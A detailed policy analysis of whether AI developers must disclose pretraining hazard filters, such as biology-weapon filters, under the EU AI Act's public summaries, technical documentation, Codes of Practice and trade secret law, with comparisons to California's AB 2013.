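California's AB 2013 also requires developers to publish documentation about their training data, but a developer can comply with both this law and the EU AI Act without disclosing its hazard filter. In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, modelrepublic objects that the California law requires unimportant details, such as the dates on which a developer began using its datasets. The law does not require developers to disclose whether the data contains information about biological weapons, or what steps they took to filter it.

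The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a voluntary scheme, gives developers points for what they disclose. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic a point for explaining how it acquires data, citing the Claude 4 system card. The card mentions data from labelling services, paid contractors and users who opted in, as well as data the company generated internally. Anthropic's EU summary for Opus 5 doesn't mention paid contractors, and its only entry under "other sources" is printed texts the company acquired. The voluntary card is more informative about sources, but a company can earn the data-acquisition point without explaining what it removed.

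Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, criticizes both the EU and the California law more broadly, arguing that disclosing a dataset's composition won't make companies accountable if their practices, standards and reasons for building it remain hidden. This applies to hazard filtering, because even a complete list of sources doesn't explain how a developer decided which papers were too dangerous to keep.

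### Late and missing summaries

Large developers published no summaries for most of the template's first year. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries and found four, for SmolLM3, Apertus, Bielik and the image model Bria 3.2. They also found a Microsoft document for Phi-4 with a similar structure, but nothing from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They report that when Euractiv asked some of the companies why, Google and OpenAI replied that they were working on understanding the requirements, and Mistral did not respond.

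The leading developers still had no summaries in March, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* offers the possible explanation that companies could delay and wait for a competitor to publish the first full summary, since the AI Office could not enforce the duty until August 2026.

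The dates on the summaries fit this explanation. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemini 3 Pro family is dated 2 July. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark is dated 8 July, but that is its second version. OpenAI's summaries are dated 29 July for GPT-5.5 and 30 July for GPT-5.2. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for Gemma 4 is dated 31 July, two days before enforcement began. GPT-5.2 had been on the EU market since 11 December 2025, so the first version of its summary is dated more than seven months after it was due.

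Developers have published summaries for newer models more promptly. Anthropic's summary for Opus 5 has the same date as the model's release, and OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra is dated the day before that model's release. Companies seem to be publishing on time because of enforcement, but these two still do not name the dangerous topics they filter, if they filter any.

In its August update, the AI Accountability Lab counted 39 summaries and judged that another 20 models should have had one. By early December 2026, its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models without one. By then, the Chinese companies Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek also had summaries. In August, MiniMax had been the only Chinese developer with one.

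Google accounts for 14 of the 46 missing summaries, Anthropic for six and OpenAI for four. The lab calls this analysis preliminary, and some of the models may not need their own summary. Google, for example, uses one summary for the whole Gemini 3 Pro family. The lab may also have missed some summaries. It found OpenAI's on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation, and came across some other companies' by accident.

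The AI Accountability Lab found no summary for gpt-oss, the model whose card discloses a CBRN filter. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, just after the duty began, and the exemptions for open-source models don't cover the public summary. This missing summary would be especially useful because readers could see for the first time how a developer treats a known hazard filter in the EU template. Without it, they can only compare a card about one model with summaries about others.

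### What the grades measure

The AI Accountability Lab grades summaries with the 242 checks that Blankvoort and colleagues developed. An evaluator gives each check a full mark, half a mark or none, and multiplies the mark by a weight that reflects the check's importance. A second person verifies the scores. Each summary receives one grade for transparency, which covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and another for usefulness, which covers whether readers can find and understand the information well enough to act on it.

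In August, the average grade was a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The AI Accountability Lab concluded that most providers were trying to "box-tick their way out" of their obligations. In the December list, smaller developers with open data, such as Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative and OpenLLM France, got the best grades. OpenAI's text models got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and most of Anthropic's got a C and a D+.

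Section 3 of the template, on data processing, follows a different pattern. The table gives transparency scores in percent, the first five from Blankvoort and colleagues and the last from AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

| Summary | Data processing | Whole document |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, first version | 100 | 92.9 |
| Bria 3.2 | 100 | 87.0 |
| Bielik v3 | 98.7 | 88.0 |
| SmolLM3 | 92.0 | 82.5 |
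| Phi-4 | 52.0 | 33.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.0 | 56.5 |

All six summaries scored higher on data processing than they did overall. It was the highest-scoring section for Claude Opus 5, even though Anthropic wrote one sentence about illegal content and entered "Not applicable" in field 3.3. Anthropic scored 36 percent for its account of public datasets. The high scores for data processing partly reflect how little information the template requires about it.

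The compulsory transparency checks in this section are worth 75 points in total. Anthropic's published scores match a total of 67.5, or exactly 90 percent, if it lost half of the 15 points for describing measures against illegal content and the evaluators excluded the optional fields. That would depart from the published method, which counts optional fields, and would mean that Anthropic lost no points for leaving field 3.3 empty.

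The checks also don't measure whether a developer discloses a hazard filter. For field 3.2, the evaluator checks whether the developer describes any measures against illegal content, and whether the description is understandable, accurate and pertinent. For field 3.3, the evaluator checks whether the developer gives any additional information and whether it is relevant to data processing. A developer could remove thousands of lawful virology papers without mentioning it and still get full marks for field 3.2.

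A company could even lose points for describing its hazard filter in field 3.2, where one check is whether the provider has kept out information about data selection practices. If an evaluator decided that removing lawful papers was data selection, the company could lose 15 of the 84 points available for usefulness in this section. Field 3.3 would be a safer place for the description, but the check for whether a provider has written anything there has a weight of only 1.

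## What must the AI Office and downstream developers be told, and who checks?

A developer that leaves its hazard filter out of the public summary will usually still have to describe it in its technical documentation, which the AI Office and national authorities can request. Companies that build products on the model are also entitled to an account of how the developer prepared its data, but this account may be too general to reveal a weapons filter. The recipients must keep trade secrets confidential, so what they learn will rarely reach the public.

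### What the technical documentation must contain

Point 2(c) of the EU AI Act's *Annex XI* requires providers to give information on the training data, including its origin, amount, main characteristics and "curation methodologies (e.g. cleaning, filtering, etc.)". They must also explain "how the data was obtained and selected" and describe "all other measures to detect the unsuitability of data sources".

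The plain meaning of "filtering" includes a hazard filter. A provider might object that the annex concerns data "used for training", and that it never used the documents it deleted. But every filter removes documents that the provider then doesn't use, so this reading would make the annex's reference to filtering pointless. The objection is fairly persuasive when applied to the public summary.

The annex is also broader than field 3.2 of the public template, which has limits that let a provider omit a hazard filter. The annex isn't confined to illegal content, and it expressly covers data selection, which field 3.2 excludes. A provider's documentation should therefore cover the removal of lawful virology papers, whether the provider calls it filtering or selection.

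The documentation may also have to explain why the developer filtered the data. Point 2(b) covers "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". Leaving out some of the available biology data is arguably such a choice, at least if the developer did it to limit what the model can do.

The annex's second section requires extra documentation for systemic-risk models, but little of it concerns pretraining data. Providers must describe in detail how they evaluated the model, how they tested it against attacks, and how they adapted it through alignment and fine-tuning. The annex therefore requires more detail about refusal training than about a filter applied before training began. The evaluation results could still hint at such a filter if, for example, the model scored very low on questions about dangerous pathogens.

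### Is weapons-relevant text "unsuitable"?

Annex XI doesn't define unsuitability. The closest thing to a definition is in the Model Documentation Form, part of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025). One field covers methods for detecting "unsuitable data sources considering the model's intended uses". Its examples are illegal content, child sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent, and personal data that the provider could not lawfully process.

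All of these examples involve breaking the law, which suggests that a lawful virology paper does not count as unsuitable. The reference to intended uses could support the same conclusion, since a paper on how viruses spread seems very suitable for training a model sold to biologists.

But the list of examples is not exhaustive ("including but not limited to"), and the intended uses can also make a document unsuitable. Elsewhere in the form, the provider describes either the uses it intends or those it prohibits. A company that prohibits weapons development would struggle to argue that a manual on producing nerve agents was suitable training material. The virology paper is less clearly unsuitable, although the company's decision to remove it is good evidence that the company considered it so.

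The field probably also covers filters that remove individual documents, although the word "sources" leaves some doubt. That word clearly fits blocking a website full of weapons manuals, but it fits less well when a developer judges the individual papers in an archive and deletes 8 percent of them. Still, the field covers methods used in "data acquisition or processing", and developers often detect one of its own examples, child sexual abuse material, file by file.

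"Unsuitable" is better read as including weapons-relevant text that a provider removed because it was dangerous. Read this way, the term covers nearly the same material as the "unwanted content" field that the AI Office proposed for the public summary in January 2025 and later narrowed. A regulator can therefore see roughly the information that the public template no longer requires.

The authorities should learn of the filter even on the narrow reading, since the provider must describe its curation and selection methods. For downstream companies, it matters which field the provider uses to disclose the filter, because they don't receive the answer about unsuitable sources.

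### The form and its readers

Providers that sign the Transparency Chapter commit to documenting at least the information listed in the form. They may fill in the form or keep the information in another format. The table lists the fields that could show some sign of a hazard filter.

| Field | Recommended length | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for key design choices in training | 200 words | Yes | Yes | No |
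| How data was obtained and selected | 300 words | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number of data points | A figure | To two significant figures | To one significant figure | No |
| Scope and main characteristics | 200 words | Yes | Yes | No |
| Data curation methodologies | 300 words | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measures to detect unsuitable sources | 400 words | Yes | Yes | No |

The figure for the amount of data is far more precise than the bands in the public summary, but it would rarely reveal a filter. Brackwater, the invented company whose filter left it with 19.9 trillion of its 20 trillion tokens, would report 2.0 × 10^13 to the AI Office, the same figure it would have reported without the filter. A filter that removed 8 percent would change the figure, but the AI Office would have nothing to compare it with, because the form has no field for the amount originally collected.

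The written answers are more useful. The curation field requires a "general description" of the processing that turned the acquired data into training data. The form's example of filtering is removing irrelevant content such as advertisements. The provider has 300 words to describe filtering, removing duplicates, converting text into tokens and everything else it did, so a hazard filter might get only a sentence or two.

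### How much detail is enough?

Annex XI sets no minimum level of detail for describing a filter. It requires a "detailed description" of the elements of the model but only "relevant information" about the development process, which includes filtering. The documentation must also be "appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". A provider should therefore write more about a filter on a highly capable model than about the same filter on a small one that knows little biology.

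Suppose Brackwater writes that it "filtered the data for quality and safety". This probably isn't enough for a powerful model, because it doesn't identify what the filter targeted. A better answer would give the method and the reason: a classifier removed documents about making biological weapons, about 0.5 percent of the text, because the company wanted to limit the model's knowledge of the subject. Neither the annex nor the form expressly requires the keyword list, the classifier's threshold or the results of tests on the filter.

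Signatories also commit to giving the AI Office any additional information it needs for its tasks, so an official who reads about a classifier can ask how often it makes mistakes. Under the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence that a provider has complied with the Act. A provider could therefore fill in every field to the recommended length and still have to explain an omission.

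Providers that haven't signed the Transparency Chapter must comply with Annex XI too. xAI, for example, signed only the code's security chapter. Under Article 53(4), as reproduced by the European Commission, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means. The provider can choose its own format but must include the information the annex requires.

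Signatories must update their documentation when the model changes and keep earlier versions for ten years after the model goes on the market. The AI Office should be able to compare the records and find out if a company weakened its filter between two versions.

However, the authorities receive the documentation only if they request it, so officials may never read a provider's account of its hazard filter. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office, typically when checking a high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants, that one company built on another company's model.

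### What downstream companies receive

The European Commission's *Annex XII* page sets out the minimum information for companies that want to build a model into their own systems. These companies receive "the type and provenance of data and curation methodologies" for the training data. The annex omits Annex XI's examples of cleaning and filtering and doesn't mention data selection or unsuitable sources.

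The missing examples probably don't change the meaning of "curation methodologies". Both annexes use the phrase for the same kind of information in the same law, and the form has a single curation field for all three groups of readers. A downstream company should therefore see the same 300 words on curation as the AI Office. The form also directs providers to make this information available to downstream companies without waiting for a request, which gives those companies an advantage over the regulator.

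A provider could tell its customers less by describing only routine cleaning in the curation field and putting its hazard filter in the field on unsuitable sources, which customers don't see. The form doesn't expressly forbid this, but a curation answer that omits the filter is incomplete, because removing weapons-relevant text is part of turning acquired data into training data. The provider's best defence would be that the curation field requires only a general description.

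Article 53(1)(b) gives downstream companies a stronger argument, because the documentation must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. If a company builds an assistant for vaccine researchers on Brackwater's model, whose filter removed many papers on dangerous pathogens, the assistant may fail on the questions its users ask most often. The company needs to know this before it chooses the model.

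Brackwater could meet that need without disclosing the filter by writing that the model has "limited knowledge of some pathogens". That would be enough for many products, though the customer might assume that the gap came from a lack of suitable sources, or that Brackwater had trained the model to refuse. A customer planning to fine-tune the model on virology papers would benefit from knowing the cause, because it affects how much the model has to learn from scratch.

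Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, describe the balance between this duty and trade secret protection as targeted transparency, in which the provider discloses only what the downstream company strictly needs to comply with the law. On that view, a company building a vaccine assistant could expect to learn about the gap in the model's knowledge but not about the threshold of the classifier that caused it.

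A company that finds the documentation too vague can ask for more. Signatories commit to answering within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances, if the company needs the information to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act. A question about whether the provider removed virology papers would often qualify, though the provider could still refuse to reveal trade secrets.

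Only companies that provide AI systems and intend to integrate the model have these rights. A hospital that buys a finished chatbot for its staff is not entitled to the documentation under Article 53(1)(b), and neither is a university researcher who studies the model.

### Open-source models without systemic risk

Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from both annexes. The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, but the training data and filtering code can stay private. Outsiders could fine-tune such a model to look for signs of filtering, but that wouldn't identify the filter's method or scope.

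Under Article 53(3), a provider covered by the exemption must still cooperate with the Commission and national authorities as necessary. The AI Office could ask about the filter if it needed the answer for one of its tasks, such as checking what the provider wrote about illegal content in its public summary. The provider might then have to reconstruct the details from its code and its employees' memories.

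Some developers that release weights will not qualify for the exemption. The documentation form distinguishes free and open-source licences from less permissive ones that restrict how people use a model, for instance on ethical grounds. A developer whose licence bans weapons development may therefore lose the exemption and have to document its filter, while a less cautious developer that imposes no restrictions would keep it.

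### Reports on systemic-risk models

The AI Office is most likely to learn about a hazard filter from the Safety and Security Model Report, because providers that sign the code's security chapter must submit this report without being asked. The chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists filtering training data as a safety mitigation, a measure that keeps large-scale risks acceptable.

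The chapter's example of data to filter is data that might give a model undesirable tendencies, such as reasoning that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. The example doesn't mention weapons, but the chapter also lists CBRN capabilities as a possible source of systemic risk, so a filter that reduces them fits the general definition of a safety mitigation.

The Model Report must describe "all safety mitigations implemented", how they meet the code's requirements, and their limitations. The code requires mitigations to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks, so a provider relying on a filter would have to discuss how easily an attacker could restore the missing knowledge. Annex XI is less demanding and might only require the provider to explain that the filter exists and roughly what it does.

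A provider might try to leave the filter out by classifying it as a data-quality measure. That classification would be hard to defend if the filter removes documents because they could help someone build a weapon. It would be more plausible for a general quality filter that happened to remove some weapons manuals because they were badly written.

Signatories may not redact the report unless national security laws require them to. They can submit it up to 15 business days after the model goes on the market if the AI Office considers them to be acting in good faith and receives an interim report. The interim report must justify why the risks are acceptable but need not fully describe the mitigations. A filtered model could therefore be on the market for about three weeks before the AI Office receives a full description of the filter.

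A provider must update the report, though not the public summary, if it later discovers that its filter missed enough documents to materially weaken its case that the risks are acceptable. It must then give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of confirming the update. Signatories must also keep a detailed description of their mitigations for at least ten years and provide it on request.

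The public sees much less. Signatories publish a summarised version of the report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They don't have to publish one if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier model that meets the code's criteria. The provider first judges whether publication is necessary, since the measure doesn't require it to ask the AI Office.

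A published version must include a high-level description of the safety mitigations. The provider may remove passages if publishing them would make its mitigations less effective or reveal sensitive commercial information. It could easily justify withholding a list of search terms on these grounds, but it would need a better argument to withhold the fact that it filtered its data for weapons-relevant text.

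### What the recipients must keep confidential

Article 78 of the EU AI Act protects the information that authorities collect under these duties, including trade secrets and confidential business information. It separately protects "public and national security interests". A list of terms that a company uses to find dangerous biology papers might qualify on both grounds. Even if competitors already used a similar list, the AI Office could keep the company's list confidential because it might help someone find the papers.

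Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing risks and exercising their powers. They must protect it against cyberattacks and delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. The record of a filter is therefore likely to last longer in the provider's own ten-year archive than in the authorities' files.

A downstream company that learned trade secrets about Brackwater's filter could not simply post them online. The confidentiality rules in Article 78 apply to the Commission, national authorities and anyone else "involved in the application of this Regulation". It's not obvious that this includes a company that merely buys access to a model. But Article 53(7) applies the same rules to information obtained under Article 53, and the introduction to the Transparency Chapter states that everyone who receives information from the form must respect them.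 Companies can also add confidentiality clauses to their contracts.

The confidentiality rules in Article 78 still let authorities exchange information and issue warnings, and the Commission can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it. If the AI Office found that a widely used filter did not work, it could warn other authorities without publishing the filter's details. Article 78 also refers to the exceptions in EU trade secret law, which Margoni and King cite as evidence that secrecy under the Act is conditional.

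### What the AI Office can check

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office can request information, get access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce risks, and impose fines. It can also request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The AI Office has been holding "technical compliance dialogues" with providers of the most advanced models since 2025, and it describes these as its first tool of choice. Officials may already have discussed hazard filters in these meetings, which leave no public record of the kind a fine would.

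*Article 101* of the AI Act caps fines at 3 percent of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher once turnover exceeds 500 million euros, so a company with a turnover of 10 billion euros could be fined up to 300 million. The Commission must let the provider respond to its preliminary findings before it decides, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

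The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in response to a request. Suppose the AI Office requests Brackwater's record of its data curation, and the company deletes the paragraph on its hazard filter before sending the record. The Commission could fine Brackwater for the omission, even though the company had lawfully left the filter out of its public summary.

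A written answer doesn't prove that a filter worked. With enough access, the AI Office could fine-tune even a closed model to see whether suppressed knowledge returned. An ordinary API connection may not allow this, so the test's value depends on the access the provider gives.

Under Recital 108, the AI Office should monitor whether providers have a copyright policy and have published a summary of their training data, without assessing individual works for copyright compliance. A novelist therefore can't rely on the Office to find out whether a company trained on a particular book. The recital concerns only copyright, so it would not prevent officials from examining a sample of the documents that a safety filter removed, but no provision requires them to.

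Staffing is another constraint. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* in July 2025, the experts who led the drafting called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They wrote the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the rules on systemic risk, but they also cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. Reading a Model Report for each would take a lot of time, and running a fine-tuning test on each much more.

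### The first requests, in August 2026

Two days after the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, described them in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models received questions about security and safety. The Commission did not contact all of them, because it had already been in close dialogue with some. Virkkunen did not name the recipients.

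On security, the Commission asked how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models. It also asked how much access companies give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. Virkkunen did not list data filtering among the subjects, which have more to do with protecting and testing a finished model than with preparing its training data.

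A provider may still have had reason to mention a filter in its reply. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports that those with systemic-risk models were also asked about their duties under Article 55. A provider that relied on filtering to reduce large-scale risks would naturally include it in a full answer about its mitigations.

More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. They included developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The requests may have led some of these developers to publish a summary.

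Companies have a strong incentive to answer the Commission's requests. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can fine a company merely for refusing a request, wherever it is headquartered. Euractiv describes a more gradual process, in which the Commission sends a second request before fining a company that fails to reply. The answers are subject to the confidentiality rules in Article 78.

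Mätzler reports that the AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream companies. An employee could use the whistleblower tool to report that a company had claimed to use a filter it never ran. A downstream company could report a provider that refused to explain why its model had so little knowledge of virology.

### Who learns of the filter, and does the public?

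The table assumes that the provider follows the Code of Practice and answers each question fully.

| Route | Who learns of the filter | When | Does the public learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The AI Office, and national authorities through it | After a request | Only if the provider publishes it |
| Downstream documentation | Companies that integrate the model or plan to | Without a request | Only if the provider publishes it |
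| Full Model Report for a systemic-risk model | The AI Office | Normally by the time the model goes on the market | Only if the provider publishes it |
| Summarised Model Report | Everyone | If publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks | Yes, unless the provider justifiably removes the passage |
| Open-source model without systemic risk | Nobody, as a matter of routine | Not applicable | Only if the provider chooses to disclose it |

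The summarised Model Report is the only one of these documents in which a provider could be required to tell the public about a hazard filter. Providers can also volunteer the information, and the Transparency Chapter encourages them to consider publishing all or part of their documentation. A company worried about revealing too much could publish its 300 words on curation and keep the rest of the form private.

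Independent evaluators might also tell the public about a filter. Signatories of the security chapter must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to their most capable models, unless a model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. This includes access to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as one not trained to refuse dangerous requests. A company can provide a version without refusals fairly easily, but restoring filtered papers to a model would require further training.

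A gap in that version's knowledge of dangerous pathogens would therefore give the evaluators good reason to suspect a filter. They could publish this finding, and the company could normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. A longer delay is possible in exceptional cases, such as when publishing the finding would materially increase the risk.

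## Are there good reasons to keep the filter secret?

There are good reasons to keep parts of a hazard filter secret, but they apply much more to its details than to its existence. Developers may worry that rivals could copy their methods, or that the information could help someone build a weapon. People often confuse these commercial and security reasons, but they don't always justify withholding the same information. A list of removed papers might be useful to an attacker but worthless to a rival, while a way to run a classifier more cheaply might interest only rivals.

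### Is the filter a trade secret?

Under Article 2(1) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), information is a trade secret if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it that way. "Secret" means that people who normally deal with such information don't generally know it and can't easily get it. Under recital 14, the holder also needs a legitimate interest in confidentiality, and trivial information doesn't count.

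The mere fact that a company uses a hazard filter may well be secret, but it has little commercial value, because filtering is common and a rival gains almost nothing by learning that one more company does it. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) lists blocklists and keyword matching among the most widely used ways of removing undesirable content before training, and describes one list of 13 million unsafe domains.

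A company could rely on a broader passage in recital 14, under which information has commercial value if its disclosure is likely to harm the holder's business interests. Brackwater, the invented company with a biology filter, might lose vaccine researchers as customers if they learned about the filter. But they would leave because of a real limitation in the product, and a court might doubt that Brackwater had a legitimate interest in hiding it.

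The same reasoning applies to the filter's topic. Some companies have also given up any claim to secrecy by disclosing it, as OpenAI did with the CBRN filter for gpt-oss. There is a slightly better case for keeping the share of text removed secret, because outsiders can rarely work it out. But that figure alone wouldn't help a rival much, since a good filter and a bad one could both remove 8 percent.

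A keyword list has a much stronger claim to trade-secret protection. Even if every term on it appears in textbooks, the directive also protects information that is secret "in the precise configuration and assembly of its components". A classifier and its threshold have the strongest claim. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier on 198,184 documents, some of them labelled by experts, and a rival with a copy of a similar private classifier could skip that work.

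Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, draws a similar distinction when discussing xAI's lawsuit against AB 2013, California's law on training-data disclosure. A company that had invented a better way of filtering data could still disclose that it filters its data without revealing the invention. xAI argues that its datasets and the ways it uses them are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

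xAI later added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect, as Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* That is a reasonable worry about sources. It is much less convincing for a hazard filter, because a rival that learns a company deleted text about nerve agents gets no hint about what to collect.

A company must comply with a legal duty to disclose information even if it is a genuine trade secret. Article 1(2)(b) of the Trade Secrets Directive preserves any EU or national rule that requires disclosure to authorities or the public in the public interest. A provider therefore couldn't cite the directive to leave a compulsory field of the template blank. It could, however, argue that the Commission should not have included the field, because recital 107 of the AI Act calls for due account of trade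 secrets.

Article 3 of the directive also permits anyone to learn a secret by testing a publicly available product, unless they have a legal duty not to, for example under a contract. A researcher with no such duty can therefore lawfully fine-tune an open-weight model to find signs of filtering. Article 5 protects people who reveal misconduct to serve the public interest, which could include an employee who discloses that a company never ran the filter it advertised.

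### What does the "precise manner" cover?

The European Commission deals with trade secrets in paragraphs 17 to 22 of its explanatory notice. The most relevant is paragraph 18, which keeps confidential "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models". A provider might argue that this covers everything about a hazard filter, including its existence.

The word "precise" makes that hard to accept. Removing dangerous text is a way of curating data, but a company that says only that it removed such text has not explained precisely how. In the next four paragraphs, the Commission similarly asks providers for the general fact and lets them withhold the detail about licensed data, crawled websites and the size of the data. Field 3.2 does the same for illegal content.

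Paragraph 18 therefore doesn't make a filter's existence confidential. A provider can usually still leave it out of the summary, because no compulsory field clearly requires it. The paragraph also links specific details to people's legal rights, which is a better argument for not disclosing the filter than trade secrecy, because it applies even to facts with no commercial value.

### Could disclosure help an attacker?

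O'Brien and colleagues acted on the security concern. They released their models and filtering code but withheld their dataset of filtered text (apparently the documents the filter picked out) "in an abundance of caution". They did so even though they had worked only with stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. The trade association CCIA has made the argument in more general terms.

How convincing the argument for secrecy is depends on what the developer would publish. An attacker gains very little from learning that a developer filtered out text on biological weapons. It might lead them to try another model, but a few unhelpful answers would probably do the same. Publishing the share of text removed doesn't identify any particular document.

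Test results are a little more sensitive, because a poor result would reveal that the filter had failed. But if the developer used a public test, an attacker with access to the model can run it too. Keeping the result secret might then do more to hide the failure from customers than from attackers.

There is a serious argument for keeping keyword lists secret. The individual terms may be harmless, but a list written by weapons specialists shows which subjects they consider most important and could help someone get material past the filter. The risk depends on who wrote the list. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract theirs from scientific documents, so it contains less specialist judgement than a list from a government laboratory would.

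A classifier is even more sensitive, because someone could use it to find dangerous documents to read rather than delete. The case for secrecy is strongest for the removed documents and any list of excluded sources. Most of this material may be lawful and already public, but a sorted collection would save an attacker a long search. Outsiders can judge a filter fairly well without seeing this material.

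The argument for secrecy is weaker for models that are already on the market. Developers apply a pretraining filter before anyone uses the model, so reading its keyword list doesn't put the missing knowledge back. Secrecy about how to get past the filter mainly protects the developer's next model. This doesn't apply to lists of sources, which could help an attacker whatever model they use.

### The case for disclosure

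Warso and colleagues argue that trade secrets should not be a "blanket justification" for withholding information about training data. One of their main concerns is that scientists cannot repeat experiments or verify claims without good documentation. An outside researcher who knows the topic a hazard filter covers can choose suitable test questions, and one who knows the developer's test result can try to reproduce it.

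Researchers can't check a claim about filtering from a public summary alone. They also need access to the model and sometimes to its weights, and Warso and colleagues point out that companies' terms of service can discourage independent safety testing. A published claim is still useful, because researchers with access then know what to test, and those without it can at least compare different developers' claims.

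Customers have a more practical interest in disclosure. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which 28 scholars and civil society groups joined in support of California, compares training-data summaries to ingredient labels. It gives the example of a medical imaging model trained only on patients above a certain age, which could miss life-threatening symptoms in younger patients. A biology filter could cause a similar problem for a laboratory that relies on a model to check its experiments for risks.

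Customers who test a model on their own work, as a company might suggest, can only find gaps they think to look for, and a filter may affect subjects that seem unrelated to its purpose. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a keyword filter for text about AI systems and other intelligent non-human entities in conflict with people. The team wanted it to catch all 230 examples in a labelled collection while removing less than 10 percent of the training data. The documents it caught were mainly about science, software, biology and ecology, and military and government matters. A customer who knew the filter's purpose but not its side effects would have no reason to test the model on ecology.

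A public statement matters most to hospitals and university researchers, who have no right to the downstream documentation.

The third argument is about accountability. In its brief in the California case, summarised in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute argues that large companies have a monopoly on information about how their systems are built, and that transparency laws can break it. Tyler Johnston, writing for modelrepublic, adds that having to write a disclosure may make a company investigate its own data, and that the resulting paper trail could later expose negligence or deception. Johnston thinks the public should know, for example, whether a developer trained its models on virology or biothreat research.

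Johnston's own evidence shows how a company can defeat this purpose. In its California disclosure, Anthropic reports "billions of tokens" of training data, which Johnston considers too low by a factor of at least 10,000. Anthropic also says the data "may include" certain material, which is too vague to hold a company to. Companies could answer compulsory questions about hazard filters in similar ways. Asking for a percentage or a test score would make it harder to be vague, although a company could still choose a flattering test.

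A more basic objection is that disclosing a filter proves little about what a model can do. Chen and colleagues' filter had only a modest effect, and even a well-filtered model can use dangerous information from a search tool. Some filters may even be counterproductive. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other teams that filtered toxic or other harmful text from pretraining data, then gave the models safety training, and found that these models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests.

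A company that writes only that it "filters harmful content" may therefore reassure people without good reason. This is a strong argument against vague statements, but not for silence. If the company names the filtered topic, readers can tell whether the filter targets knowledge or behaviour, and if it also publishes a test result, they have some evidence of whether the filter worked.

### How much should a developer disclose?

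A developer can choose from several levels of detail. The table runs from the least to the most revealing.

| What the developer publishes | What readers gain | Best reason to withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| That it used a filter | Very little | Some customers may object |
| The topic | They know where to look for gaps | Some customers may go elsewhere |
| The training stage and share of text removed | A rough idea of the filter's reach | Rivals may learn a little |
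| Test results with and without the filter | Evidence of whether it worked | A poor result could attract attackers |
| The type of filter and its threshold | A basis for criticising the method | Rivals could copy the design |
| The keyword list | They can look for harmless subjects it might catch | It could help someone get material past the filter |
| The classifier | They can measure its errors directly | It could help someone find dangerous documents |

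Many developers stay near the top of the table. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that they now tend not to publish their filtering scripts and results. It cites the technical report for Google's Gemma, which covers filtering in one paragraph about reducing "the risk of unwanted or unsafe utterances". That phrase describes what the model might write, so it doesn't establish that Google filtered out dangerous knowledge.

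The harm in publishing a keyword list depends on the subject being filtered. *Alignment Pretraining* includes the 20 keywords that triggered its filter most often and the reasons for removing documents. Keywords such as "Superintelligence" and "The Terminator" don't help anyone build a weapon, but a developer with a weapons filter would have good reason to be more careful about publishing its list.

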